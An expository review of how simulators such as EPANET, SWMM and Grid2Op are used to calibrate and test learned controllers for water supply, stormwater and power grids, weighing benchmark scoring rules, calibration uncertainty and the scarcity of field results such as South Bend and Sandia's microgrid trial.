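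### What an ordinary day reveals about a pipe

EPANET simulates a water network as a series of steady flows, often an hour apart. At each step it finds flows and pressures for which the water entering every junction equals the water leaving it, and the pressure lost along every pipe agrees with a friction formula. It then updates the tank levels and repeats. According to EPANET's *The Network Model*, a tank stops supplying water at its minimum level and stops filling at its maximum. *Effect of Drinking Water Distribution System Design on Antimicrobial Delivery to Pigs*, a study of farm plumbing, points out that EPANET assumes water is incompressible and every pipe is full. The assumption that pipes are full fails when a long burst or pump failure drains them and lets air in.

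To calibrate such a model, engineers adjust customers' demands, the roughness of the pipes and the characteristics of the pumps. Ordinary days reveal little about roughness. Water engineers express pressure as head, the height in metres to which it could lift water, and under the widely used Hazen–Williams formula the head lost in a pipe is proportional to

(Q/C)^1.852,

where Q is the flow and C describes how smooth the pipe is. Suppose a main loses 0.1 metres of head on an ordinary day, and the model's C is 25 per cent too high. The model then gives a loss of 0.07 metres, an error of about 3 centimetres that a pressure gauge could easily miss. If a burst raises the flow tenfold, the real loss is 7.1 metres and the model gives 4.7. Some engineers open hydrants at night before they calibrate, to create larger flows on purpose.

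*Battle of the Water Calibration Networks* reports on a competition in which fourteen teams from universities, utilities and consultancies calibrated a model of the same real system. The system was fairly small, with 11 pumps, 7 tanks and 56.7 kilometres of pipe (Ostfeld 2016, *04 Calibration Networks*). The paper calls calibration "neither unique nor a straightforward technical task" and says that success depends partly on the modeller's experience and intuition. Two models with different roughness values could therefore match the same measurements but predict different effects from a burst, much as the two explanations of the 1996 grid outage implied different ways it could have been prevented.

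### Demand at low pressure

By default, EPANET is demand-driven. The user enters how much water customers take at each node, and the program delivers it whatever the pressure. EPA's *Analyzing a Network*, part of the program's manual, says that full demands are met even if negative pressures result. The release notes for EPANET 2.2 call this "a physical impossibility" and introduce a pressure-driven alternative. With the usual exponent of 0.5, a node that wants a flow Q receives

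q = Q·√((p − p₀)/(p_f − p₀)),

where p is the pressure, p₀ the minimum below which nothing comes out, and p_f the pressure needed for full service. Above p_f the node receives Q, and below p₀ it receives nothing.

At a pressure of 5 metres, a node with Q = 10 litres per second, p₀ = 0 and p_f = 20 metres receives 10 × √(5/20), or 5 litres per second. The demand-driven model still assigns it 10 litres per second.

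| Pressure at the node | Demand-driven | Pressure-driven, p_f = 20 m | Pressure-driven, p_f = 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 m | 10 L/s | 0 L/s | 0 L/s |
| 5 m | 10 L/s | 5 L/s | 10 L/s |
| 10 m | 10 L/s | 7.1 L/s | 10 L/s |
| 20 m | 10 L/s | 10 L/s | 10 L/s |

The last column matters because 0.1 is EPANET's default value for p_f. A developer who switches to pressure-driven analysis without changing it gets almost the same results as with demand-driven analysis, except at pressures near or below zero.

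The error also affects the calculated pressure. Suppose a single pipe feeds the node from a source with 30 metres of head, on level ground, and loses 0.35q² metres. Demand-driven analysis assumes customers receive all their water, which gives a loss of 35 metres and a pressure of −5 metres. In the pressure-driven model, q² = 5p, so p = 30 − 1.75p. The pressure is 10.9 metres and customers receive 7.4 litres per second. The demand-driven model therefore overstates supply and understates pressure. In that model, a learned controller penalised for unmet demand would receive no penalty, and one penalised for low pressure would receive far too large a penalty.

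Walski's *What Happens When the Pressure Gets Really Low* explains that demand-driven models are adequate for engineers because pressure in most developed countries is high and steady. Innovyze's *About pressure related demand*, the manual for a commercial program, notes that a model fitted to measured demands already includes the effect of pressure indirectly. Such a model remains valid as long as conditions resemble those of the calibration, but in a serious burst they differ.

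The pressure-driven formula is itself a simplification. *Pressure‐dependent demand under pressure‐deficient conditions* (Walski, Havard and colleagues, 2019) shows that at very low pressure some taps are higher than the water can rise. If the head at street level is 3 metres, a shower 4 metres up gets nothing, while the formula predicts 39 per cent of normal flow for the building. EPA's *Pressure Dependent Experimental Data* contains measurements of flow against pressure for individual fixtures in a laboratory plumbing rig, which researchers used to set a model's parameters. These are good data about taps, but a town's response also depends on the height of its buildings, on private storage tanks and on whether people fill their baths when they hear of a burst.

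Much of the other work on pressure-driven models is verification, testing whether the program reaches a solution and how fast. For example, *Pressure Flow–Based Algorithms for Pressure-Driven Analysis of Water Distribution Networks* examines how reliably a new solution method converges. Few studies appear to compare a whole pressure-driven model with measurements from a real shortage.

Modelling a burst adds another uncertain number, the exponent γ. EPANET can represent the leak as flow through an opening, q = Cp^γ, where C now stands for the size of the opening and γ is 0.5 for a nozzle. A long split in a plastic pipe can widen as pressure rises, which makes γ larger. Halving the pressure reduces the leak by 29 per cent if γ is 0.5 and by 65 per cent if γ is 1.5, so a controller's reward for lowering pressure around a burst depends heavily on a value that nobody knows when the pipe breaks.

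### Pressure waves after a pump stops

EPANET cannot simulate the first seconds after a pump loses power because it treats water as incompressible, which rules out pressure waves. Engineers use transient models instead. A sudden change of velocity Δv changes the head by aΔv/g, where a is the wave speed and g is gravitational acceleration. With a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, stopping a flow of 0.5 metres per second lowers the head by about 51 metres, more than the head in many mains. The pressure can then fall below atmospheric pressure, and dirty water can enter through leaks.

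*Transient Modeling of a Full-Scale Distribution System* (2010) compares simulated pressures with recordings from three real events at a treatment plant that led to negative pressures at many places in the network. The recordings came from 9 to 12 sites, and the model had about 15,000 nodes and pipes. The simulated pressures matched the recordings reasonably well while they stayed positive, but once they went negative, the simulated swings were larger than the real ones. According to the paper, such comparisons are scarce for large networks.

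*Comparison of Pressures Simulated Using Transient Analysis with Field Data*, which appears to cover the same events, attributes the mismatch to greater energy loss in the real network. Air in the pipes, small pipes left out of the model and uncertainty about where customers draw water all affect that loss. The simulator became inaccurate where the danger began, as the critics' argument would predict, but it exaggerated the pressure swings. For a controller that passed a test in this model, the real pipes would probably have been easier to manage, at least in these three events.

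### Calibrating a drainage model

SWMM divides a city into small areas. In each one, some rain fills hollows, some soaks into the ground and the rest runs off to a drain at a rate that depends on slope and roughness. The program then calculates how the water moves through the pipes, including backward flow when they are full. Water that escapes into the streets is harder to model, so engineers often need a second model for the surface.

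Broekhuizen, Leonhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Event selection and two-stage approach for calibrating models of green urban drainage*, tested how much the choice of calibration storms matters. They modelled 10.2 hectares of the Swedish city of Luleå and calibrated 13 parameters in 14 different ways, each time with six storms. They then tried the results on 19 storms from another year. Their measure of fit was

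NSE = 1 − Σ(Sᵢ − Oᵢ)²/Σ(Oᵢ − Ō)²,

where S is the simulated flow, O the observed flow and Ō its average. A perfect match scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0. All 14 calibrations passed the researchers' threshold of 0.5 on the storms used to fit them, but they passed it on only 7 to 13 of the 19 new ones.

Every version failed on the storm with the highest peak flow among the 19, overestimating that peak by a factor of up to three. The peak, 53 litres per second, was lower than several in the calibration set, but the rain was more intense. Its heaviest half hour averaged 11.1 millimetres per hour, and no calibration storm had exceeded 8.6. Most of the rain fell in a single intense burst, so Broekhuizen and colleagues suspect that it fell unevenly across the area. This is only one storm, and SWMM also failed on several of the smallest ones, so the study does not show that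 the model gets steadily worse as storms grow. The storm also came nowhere near causing a flood.

Rainfall was uncertain in the other storms too, since the only gauge stood about 500 metres outside the area. During calibration the program could scale each storm's rainfall, and the best factors ranged from 0.48 to 2.92. A controller working in real time can't make this correction, because it depends on how much water reaches the outlet, which isn't yet known.

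Broekhuizen and colleagues also describe earlier work by Tscheikner-Gratl and colleagues, who calibrated a model on ten storms one at a time. They could not match the model to two of the storms. Each of the other eight calibrations predicted at most six of the remaining storms, and the calibrated models gave different flood volumes for the same design storm, the artificial storm engineers use to size drains. Tamellini (2025), in *Optimizing hydrological modelling on real urban catchment*, reports that choosing calibration storms by total rainfall gave accurate runoff volumes, while choosing them by short-term intensity or by the timing of the rain worked better for peak flows. A developer therefore needs to know whether a controller's score depends on runoff volume or peak flow before accepting a model as calibrated.

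### Learning to control stormwater

In *Deep reinforcement learning for the real time control of stormwater systems* (2020), Mullapudi, Lewis and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply deep reinforcement learning to stormwater. They used a calibrated SWMM model of 4 square kilometres of Ann Arbor, Michigan, where 11 connected basins hold back runoff. The controller set the valves at the basins' outlets. They trained it on a single simulated storm that dropped 63.5 millimetres of rain in six hours, a size expected about once in 25 years.

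The results depended strongly on the score. With the simplest score, the controller opened and shut a basin's valve in rapid bursts, which would be unacceptable in practice. With the most detailed score, it kept the outflow nearly constant by leaving the valve 54 per cent open for the entire storm, so a fixed opening of the right size would have done the same.

Controlling three basins was much harder. One version had not settled on a strategy after 25,000 simulated storms and about 52 days of computing. A revised version scored better but adjusted only the basin furthest upstream. Mullapudi and colleagues then tested it on 70 artificial storms that lasted from five minutes to 24 hours, with expected frequencies from once a year to once a century. It clearly improved on the uncontrolled system in storms that lasted more than two hours and were expected once a decade or less often.

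It is encouraging that the controller improved results across so many storms after training on one. But all 70 storms were simulated in the same SWMM model, with rain falling evenly over the area. Uneven rain is the suspected cause of the worst failure in Luleå. The test storms varied only in size and duration, although the paper mentions blocked pipes, broken sensors and failed valves as hazards of real drainage systems. The researchers ruled out a field test as unsafe because the controller learns by making mistakes. They planned to use the Ann Arbor system, which already had wireless sensors and valves, as a testbed later.

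### Controllers of 2025 and 2026

*From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models in place of a controller trained by trial and error. One reads official weather warnings from the web. The other combines them with sensor readings and written operating experience, and recommends which pumps to start before the rain arrives. A final check determines whether the system follows this advice or keeps the existing rules, which start each pump when the water in its tank reaches a set level.

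The test used a calibrated SWMM model of a sewer system in eastern China with seven pumps, and ten real rainstorms from 2015 and 2016. Compared with the existing rules, the controller reduced flooding and sewer overflow by between 69.1 per cent, in the worst storm, and 90.6 per cent. The total volume over the ten storms fell by 77 per cent, from about 1.17 million cubic metres to 264,000. Model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the next half hour and picks the best action, achieved an 85 per cent reduction overall, but with perfect rainfall forecasts, complete knowledge of the network and unlimited computing time.

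The system keeps the old rules as a fallback, which is a sensible safeguard. All ten storms came with official warnings, though, so the tests do not show how it handles a false alarm. In a cloudburst that nobody forecast, it would keep the old rules and lose its advantage. The study included no field trial, and its rainfall data were hourly, which can hide a short, intense burst. Rewording the prompts also changed the results, with a variation of 4.8 per cent for the steadiest of the four language models tested.

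On the supply side, *WaterAdmin* (2026) uses AI agents to operate pumps and valves on NET3, a 97-node network included with EPANET. Its use of pressure-driven demand is a good choice, but it leaves the pumps at the tanks to EPANET's built-in rules. *PI-HydroGNN*, a learned model for finding leaks and running networks efficiently, also uses pressure-driven demand. Its data cover 60 simulated days in hourly steps, or 1,440 snapshots per network, so they cannot contain a pressure wave.

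Other controllers rely on models that represent real pipes less closely. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) trains a controller for chlorine dosing partly on a neural network that imitates EPANET, so errors in either can affect the controller. *Combined Particle Swarm Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Water Level Control* tunes a reservoir controller on a model of a single tank, with a simulation time of ten seconds. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, notes that EPANET was designed for studying predefined scenarios, not for real-time control. The collection's water network is small because larger ones would take much more computing power.

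*Performance-Guaranteed Reference Tracking With Power Directionality Constraints* (2026) derives a mathematical guarantee for stormwater control. Unlike test runs, the guarantee covers every case within its assumptions, but it applies only to the modelled watershed. In water treatment, *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of controllers for filtration membranes, finds that many reinforcement learning studies have been validated only against models. It lists sensor noise, ageing membranes and changing water quality as reasons why controllers may perform worse in a real plant.

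### Measured results in South Bend

Real-time control has a much better field record when the controller is not trained entirely in simulation. South Bend, Indiana, has combined sewers, which carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes and overflow into the river when they fill up. AP (2012) reported 70 to 80 overflows a year before the city introduced its control system. According to Landers (2021), the city installed sensors from 2008 and automated valves from 2010. An optimisation algorithm uses the sensor readings to hold water back where there is room. A hydraulic model simulates coming storms, and machine learning helps predict how the weather will affect the sewers.

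Luis Montestruque, who founded the company that developed the system, told Landers that overflows had fallen by more than 70 per cent. EPA gives the same percentage and puts the reduction at roughly 1 billion gallons a year. The city's overflows had been as high as 2 billion gallons a year, and a 70 per cent cut from that level would be 1.4 billion, so the baseline is unclear. The city also spent about $150 million on a larger programme that included treatment plant upgrades and some sewer separation, so the control system can be credited with only part of the improvement.

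Even so, these are measurements from a real river, which simulated tests of controllers do not provide. They mostly cover ordinary rain, since a sewer that overflows 70 times a year does not need an extreme storm to overflow. A controller could therefore cut the annual total by 70 per cent and still make the worst flood of the decade slightly worse.

South Bend also shows how sensors can improve a simulator. The city's public works director said that its original plan relied on inaccurate data and would have made many of the largest structures the wrong size. With data from about 160 sensors, planners compared "millions and millions" of alternatives and found a plan that cost $437 million less. Simulating so many cases was useful because the engineers had first improved the model with measurements and could refine the best plans before building anything.

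### Is the argument as strong for water?

Drinking water operators usually have more time to respond to a failure than grid operators do. If a town uses 500 cubic metres an hour and its tank holds 5,000, the tank lasts ten hours after the pumps stop, or five if a burst loses another 500 an hour. That gives a crew time to close valves by hand or bring in a generator. Low pressure in one district also does not normally trip equipment in the next, so a modest error in the model is less likely than in a grid cascade to produce a completely different sequence of events.

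Drainage controllers have much less time to act. Mullapudi and colleagues give a peak flow of 0.35 cubic metres per second for their training storm, which would fill 1,000 cubic metres of spare storage in 48 minutes. The wrong action can also do lasting harm. If a controller holds water back to protect the streets downstream and the storm turns out larger than expected, it may have no storage left, and the area upstream then floods.

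Drainage has a useful fallback because many basins and sewers drain by gravity, and engineers know from decades of experience how they behave without active control. In South Bend, operators can also override the control system at any time, according to *South Bend, Indiana Reduces Combined Sewer Overflow*, an account by Xylem, which sells the system. Both safeguards work best early, since opening a valve does little for a basin that is already overflowing. Operators also need accurate level readings to make a good decision to override.

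A storm can flood the sensors that provide those readings and also cause a power cut that stops both the pumps and the communications. Suppose a storm causes 100 units of flooding under the old rules and 23 under a new controller when the pumps have power, but 300 under either when they don't. In a simulator where the pumps always run, the new controller reduces flooding by 77 per cent. With a one-in-five chance of a power cut, the expected flooding is 140 units under the old rules and 78 under the new controller, a reduction of 44 per cent. The reduction could be somewhat larger if the controller had emptied the tanks before the power failed.

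Developers can already test how controllers handle equipment failures, because switching off a pump or freezing a sensor reading takes only a few lines of code in EPANET or SWMM. Some researchers have started. For example, Tian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pei and colleagues of drainage control during communication failures. It is harder to find out how often pumps, sensors and communications fail together in a severe storm, which neither program can calculate.

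## How learned grid controllers have been tested

Most published tests of learned grid controllers use the same simulator the controllers were trained in. A controller that passes has learned to run the simulated grid, and what this means for a real grid depends partly on how much the simulator includes. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025) notes that studies of learned voltage and frequency control usually leave out the detailed behaviour of solar plants, wind plants and customers' load. The value of a test also depends on what the simulator does once the grid begins to fail, and in the best-known tests the simulation ends at that point.

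### Contests that end with the first lost customer

In 2019 researchers began a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), in which entrants' programs operate a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The contests are based on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning produced the best results in the first contest, and that any cascading failure ended a scenario with a score of zero. In the 2020 contest the scenarios lasted a week, or 2,016 steps, and the programs could see the complete state of the grid at every step. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a scenario ended as soon as any customers at a substation lost supply.

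The organisers also added an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning. In the 2021 contest it attacked at random times, about once a day on average, and disconnected only one line at a time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that too aggressive an opponent could turn the contest into an unrealistic game. That concern is sensible for a contest, but real disturbances can be more severe than these attacks. Some of the cascades in BPA's outage records began with two outages almost at once.

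*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from grid operators in France, Britain and Germany, presents a standard benchmark built on the same simulator, Grid2Op. The controller has to run an artificial grid of 14, 36 or 118 substations for a month, or about 8,000 steps. At each step it reads the output of every generator, the demand and the loading of every line, and chooses an action. In most tasks it can open or close a line, or move a piece of equipment from one busbar to another in the same substation, which changes the path the power takes. In the other tasks it adjusts the output of power plants. Grid2Op then solves the AC power-flow equations to find the next state.

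Some lines go out for planned maintenance, and in the harder tasks an opponent disconnects others. The simulator also disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps. At each step the controller receives the score

R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost,

where the first term rewards keeping the grid running, the second rewards spare capacity on the lines and penalises overloads, and the third charges for changes to generation and for energy losses. The researchers set the weights α, β and η. The episode ends as soon as generation no longer meets total demand or any part of the grid becomes disconnected.

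A cascade can therefore begin in RL2Grid but not get very far. When an overloaded line trips, its power moves to other lines and may overload them too, but the episode ends at the first loss of supply. The simulation never reaches restoration or the later waves of a cascade, when outages spread most readily in BPA's records. However many collapses a controller goes through in training, it gets no practice at restarting the grid.

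The rules also count deliberate load shedding and splitting the grid into islands as failures that end the episode, though both are standard emergency measures. An RL2Grid episode would have ended at the first of the power cuts that probably saved the Texas grid in February 2021.

The size of a blackout does not affect the penalty under such rules. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the 2022 contest penalized a blackout according to all the electricity still to be supplied in the scenario. Suppose a 3,000 MW grid loses one 10 MW substation halfway through a week-long scenario, and the scenario ends there. The penalty covers the remaining 84 hours of supply to the whole grid, or 252,000 megawatt-hours. If crews had repaired the substation in two hours, its customers would have gone without 20 megawatt-hours. A collapse of the entire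 grid at the same moment would bring the same penalty, so the scoring does not reward a controller for keeping a blackout small.

RL2Grid is a reasonable test for a controller that only relieves overloaded lines in the normal and alert states and hands over to people or other equipment when supply fails. The result is misleading only when a developer uses it to support a claim about emergencies.

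### How well the controllers did

Marchesini and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms on switching tasks, with and without simple rules based on operators' practice. One rule is to do nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its capacity. Another is to return the grid to its original layout in calm periods. The table shows the best result on each grid, as the share of the month that the grid survived.

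| Grid | Learned policy alone | With operators' rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, opponent and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Even the best result on the larger grids, 0.29, is less than nine days. The researchers limited each run to 48 hours of computing and used standard algorithms rather than the strongest contest entries, so higher scores may be possible. The results show how much the controllers gained from rules that kept them from acting on quiet days. A version of one algorithm with explicit safety constraints did worse and still broke those constraints, even on the smallest grid.

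The way the researchers chose the available actions also favours ordinary operation. A substation with two busbars, L lines, G generators and D loads has

2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1

possible switching actions. With four lines, two generators and one load, that is 55, but some substations in the larger grids have more than 65,000. To make the easier tasks manageable, the researchers ranked actions by how long the grid survived with each one "in normal conditions" and kept the best. An action that is useful only in an emergency could rank low and drop out before training starts.

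The paper lists what the benchmark still lacks. Its grids are smaller than real ones, which have hundreds or thousands of buses, and its demand and generation data are synthetic. Real operators must ensure that the grid survives the loss of any single component, whereas the benchmark's opponent only samples such losses at random. Operators also do everything they can to prevent overheating rather than letting overloaded lines trip, and they cannot connect every piece of equipment to every busbar. The list also includes better models of batteries, maintenance and phase-shifting transformers, which steer power between lines, but it does not include restoration.

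### Losing up to five lines

In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) tested a controller against much more severe damage in Grid2Op. They used a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, raised the load by 25 per cent and started each run with one to five lines out. An opponent then attacked heavily loaded lines at every step. The controller switched between two learned policies, one for general use and one for when a line came close to its limit.

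Without the controller, the grid lasted an average of 70 of the 100 steps after losing one line, and less than one step after losing five. With the controller, it lasted 95 steps after losing one line and 99 after losing five. It is odd that the controller did better with five lines missing, because if losing a particular line brings the grid down, losing that line and four others should usually be at least as dangerous. The difference may come from the test rather than the controller's skill.

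Even this test simulated little of a cascading failure. Peter and Korkali report that the grid often failed in a single step, because so many lines overloaded at once that the power-flow equations became unsolvable. A missing solution can result from a real voltage collapse or from a numerical failure in the solver. Either way, the simulator cannot calculate a next state for the controller to learn from.

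They also tried training a controller to minimise cascading failures. It often let one catastrophic failure bring down the grid quickly, which stopped further failures from accumulating. They therefore rewarded survival time instead. A developer who looked only at the number of cascading failures could have mistaken the first controller for a success.

### Emergency control in the HADREC project

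Grid2Op steps from one settled state to the next, so it cannot test a controller that has to act within seconds of a fault. The HADREC project tested such controllers in a dynamic simulator. Its final report, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), covers work from 2019 to 2022 with Google, the software company V&R Energy and the utility PacifiCorp.

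The main controller sheds load when voltage fails to recover after a short circuit. On an artificial 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid, it reads voltages and demand and, at every step, can disconnect up to 20 per cent of the load at each of 258 buses. Huang, who led the project before it ended, reports that the team trained it on 14,000 scenarios, which combined 100 patterns of generation and demand with faults at 140 buses, each lasting 0.1 seconds. They tested it on 56,000 scenarios, which combined 200 patterns with faults at 280 buses, lasting from 0.08 to 0.4 seconds.

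The controller disconnected 26 per cent less load on average than conventional load-shedding rules and did better than them in all but 0.3 per cent of the test scenarios, or about 170. Huang's slides do not show how badly it did in the worst of these, which matters more in an emergency than its average performance.

The test covered more fault locations and longer faults than the training did, which is a strength. But the team took its patterns of generation and demand from only two months of hourly cases, choosing a representative sample. Each scenario began with a fault at one bus, and none appears to have included storm damage, a cascade already under way or a restart.

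The team also built a hybrid controller that switches between learned and rule-based control. They tested it on 110 cases, including 20 extreme faults. The project plan required at least ten extreme faults that were not used to train the learned part. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports that the hybrid met its targets but does not give its results on the extreme faults.

For a more realistic test, PacifiCorp supplied 1,008 snapshots from its control-room system, and the team scaled the method up to a grid of about 20,000 buses. According to the report's public summary, the technology responded about 20 per cent faster than present practice and cut generation tripped by 70 per cent. According to Huang's slides, these percentages come from one case study, in which the learned controller tripped a single 300 MW generator while conventional protection tripped eight generators totalling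 1,000 MW. The starting conditions came from a real grid, but the fault and the response were simulated. The report lists no follow-on funding.

HADREC provides a good reason to want learned controllers. On a 300-bus test grid, the learned controller found an action in 0.7 seconds, while model predictive control took 63.3 seconds. Huang allows only 5 seconds for emergency control, so model predictive control could act too late to prevent a collapse, even with a better model.

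### A British grid with fixed voltages

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, trained a controller to steady the grid's frequency after a line fails. It does this by changing the admittance of other lines, which is a measure of how easily they carry current. The simulator represents the British grid with 54 buses and 114 lines, and follows the voltage angle θᵢ at each bus with the swing equation

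mᵢθ̈ᵢ + γᵢθ̇ᵢ = Pᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Here m is inertia, γ is damping and P is the power entering or leaving the grid at the bus. K depends on a line's admittance and the voltages at its two ends. After a line fails, the controller receives the state of the whole grid and makes one set of adjustments.

The researchers tested the controller on 105 faults, each the loss of one line. They left out the other nine lines because losing any of them would split the grid. On average, the controller reduced frequency fluctuations in the ten seconds after a fault by about 53 per cent. Most of the improvement came in the severe cases, and one mild case got slightly worse. A version with adjustable equipment on only five lines did nearly as well and would be much cheaper to try.

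The paper describes training on all the single-line faults and does not mention holding any out for testing. The 53 per cent therefore shows how well the controller learned these faults, not how it would handle new ones. The grid model also fixes every voltage at its nominal value, so it cannot simulate a voltage collapse or the kind of overvoltage that brought down the Iberian grid. Park and colleagues leave multiple faults and real grids to further work. They cite the Texas crisis of 2021 as one reason for the research and attribute it to line outages. However, frozen equipment and fuel shortages caused most of the generation losses, and a test of line faults would not cover those.

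### Fitting a controller to the simulator's errors

Training fits a learned controller to the simulator's errors as well as to the physics, a risk that hand-set rules mostly avoid. Suppose a controller can choose among actions that would work equally well in reality, and the simulator's estimate of each action's performance has a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Training favours the action whose error makes it look best. On average, the estimate for that action is too high by about 2.2σ with 50 actions, and by about 4.3σ with the 73,000 or so in RL2Grid's largest task. If an engineer chose an action without using the simulator, the average error would be zero.

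This calculation exaggerates the difference because errors for similar actions tend to be similar, and engineers tune hand-set rules in simulators too. But a rule with three or four settings can adapt far less to a simulator's peculiarities than a neural network can.

A lower figure for load shedding can hide the same problem. For example, a conventional rule might disconnect 1,000 MW after a fault, while a learned controller disconnects only 740 MW, which is enough in the simulator. If air conditioners stall in the real grid and the true requirement is 850 MW, the conventional rule sheds enough load and the learned controller does not. Some of the shedding that seemed unnecessary in the simulator was a margin against the simulator's errors. HADREC's controller partly addresses this because it keeps reading the voltages and can shed more load at the next step. That works if the voltage falls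 slowly enough for another step to help.

### Training on the wrong grid on purpose

Developers can check how much model errors matter by training a controller on one model and testing it on another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this together with ISO New England, a regional grid operator, in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. Their controllers adjust equipment such as generators to bring voltages back within limits. Earlier work used much smaller models. For example, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran tens of thousands of scenarios on a 14-bus grid in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

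Shi and colleagues put deliberate errors into the line impedances of two test grids, one with 14 buses and one with 200. In the worst version, every line had a random error of up to 20 per cent in either direction. They trained controllers on the faulty model for 10,000 episodes and tested them on the correct one for 5,000. These controllers still corrected the voltages nearly as well as those trained on the correct model, though energy losses were somewhat higher.

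This test is good evidence that such a controller does not depend on exact line data. But engineers know line impedances better than most things about a grid. In the replays of real disturbances, the damaging errors were in load models, plant controls and protective settings, none of which this test varied.

The team also trained a controller on a model of the New England grid, simplified to about 1,200 buses, using 20 selected contingencies, each the loss of one or two components. They then tested it in 5,000 scenarios based on ten new contingencies, and it corrected the voltages in one step every time. If the 5,000 scenarios were independent, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.06 per cent on the failure rate. But they contain only ten patterns of damage, and ten successes with randomly chosen patterns would give a limit of 26 per cent. The team selected these ten for variety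 and difficulty, so even that limit is a rough guide. Despite the paper's title, all these tests took place in simulation.

A developer can go further by varying the model throughout training, so that the controller cannot rely on any one version. HADREC included such a method, which trains the controller across a range of grid conditions and then adapts it to the present ones in about five minutes. That is fast enough to follow changes over a day, but too slow for a cascade like Huang's example, the 2011 blackout in the Pacific Southwest, in which several events came less than five seconds apart. The controller would have to adapt before the emergency, to conditions that someone had anticipated and simulated.

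### A filter that simulates each action first

Another safeguard is a filter that checks every action before the controller takes it. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, combined such a filter with a learned controller in Grid2Op. The controller could disconnect one line at a time or do nothing. The filter simulated each action one step ahead and replaced it with no action if any line would exceed 98 per cent of its capacity.

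The stress test consisted of 20 episodes on a 14-bus grid with a forced line outage. Each could last up to 200 steps.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learned policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

In the two-level version, a high-level policy proposes changes to the grid's layout and a lower level carries them out after the check. The filter tripled the survival time of the plain policy. Malik describes the safety limits as "hard invariants", but the middle row shows lines reaching 114 per cent of capacity with the filter switched on. The outage itself probably overloaded the lines, and a filter that only blocks bad actions would leave that overload in place.

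The claim that plain policies are brittle rests on these 20 episodes. On a larger grid that was not used in training, the plain policy survived all 200 steps without a filter, and its peak loading was about the same as the full system's. It is unclear which grid this was, because it has 59 lines in one part of the paper and 118 buses in another, and those are two different grids in RL2Grid. The result is therefore weak evidence that a controller trained on a small grid can safely run a large one.

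The filter in these tests had a perfect model, because it used the same simulator that produced the outcome. On a real grid, its model would be imperfect. Suppose two parallel lines have the same reactance in the model, so that each should carry half the power, but the real reactance of one is 20 per cent lower. That line carries 1.25 times as much power as the other, or 55.6 per cent of the total. If the filter predicts that the line will be loaded to 98 per cent and approves the action, the real loading is 109 per cent. A wider safety margin would cover this error but would also block more harmless actions.

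A filter has to check the right quantities as well as predict them accurately. No margin on line loading would have helped in the Iberian blackout, where the danger came from high voltage and no line was overloaded. A filter also has to look far enough ahead, and Malik recommends longer simulations to catch overloads that develop slowly.

Other designs build the limits into training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020), which came out of HADREC, used this approach on a 39-bus grid and tested the controller on faults not used in training. A developer can also keep conventional load-shedding relays as a backup to the learned controller. The relays would still act if the controller failed to, unless it had already disconnected the customers they were supposed to shed.

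### Real equipment and real grids

Each step towards a live grid replaces some of the simulation with the real thing.

| Test | What is real | What is still simulated or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios in the same simulator | Nothing | Everything |
| A different model or grid | Nothing | Everything, but with different errors |
| Hardware in the loop | Some equipment and its communications | The rest of the grid |
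| Advisory use | Measurements and operators | The effect of advice that operators reject |
| Live control | Everything | States the grid does not enter during the trial |

Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a controller that went through most of these steps. It coordinates solar inverters, batteries and other equipment on a local network to keep the voltage near its target. After testing it in simulation, the team connected it to commercial inverters in a laboratory, with a real-time simulator representing the surrounding grid. These tests showed how the controller performed when messages arrived late or data links slowed down. Rachid Darbali-Zamora, an engineer on the project, said that simulations do not really capture such communication problems. Sandia does not describe any particular fault that the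 laboratory tests uncovered, so the tests are better evidence that the controller can tolerate delays than that simulation had hidden a danger.

The team then ran the controller at a wind research facility and a university microgrid that includes a data centre, both in Lubbock, Texas. They compared a full day with the controller on and a full day with it off, and Darbali-Zamora said the improvement was visible in the voltage graphs. Voltage at the site usually runs about 5 per cent too high, and the controller brought it closer to the target.

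This result was measured on real equipment, unlike those for the transmission controllers above. But it compares only two days, and even if the controller made no difference, the day with it on would have the better voltage half the time. Five pairs of days that all favoured the controller would be much more convincing, since chance alone would produce that result only about 3 per cent of the time. Voltage at the site is regularly too high, which makes a lucky day less likely, but the published account gives no figures for the improvement.

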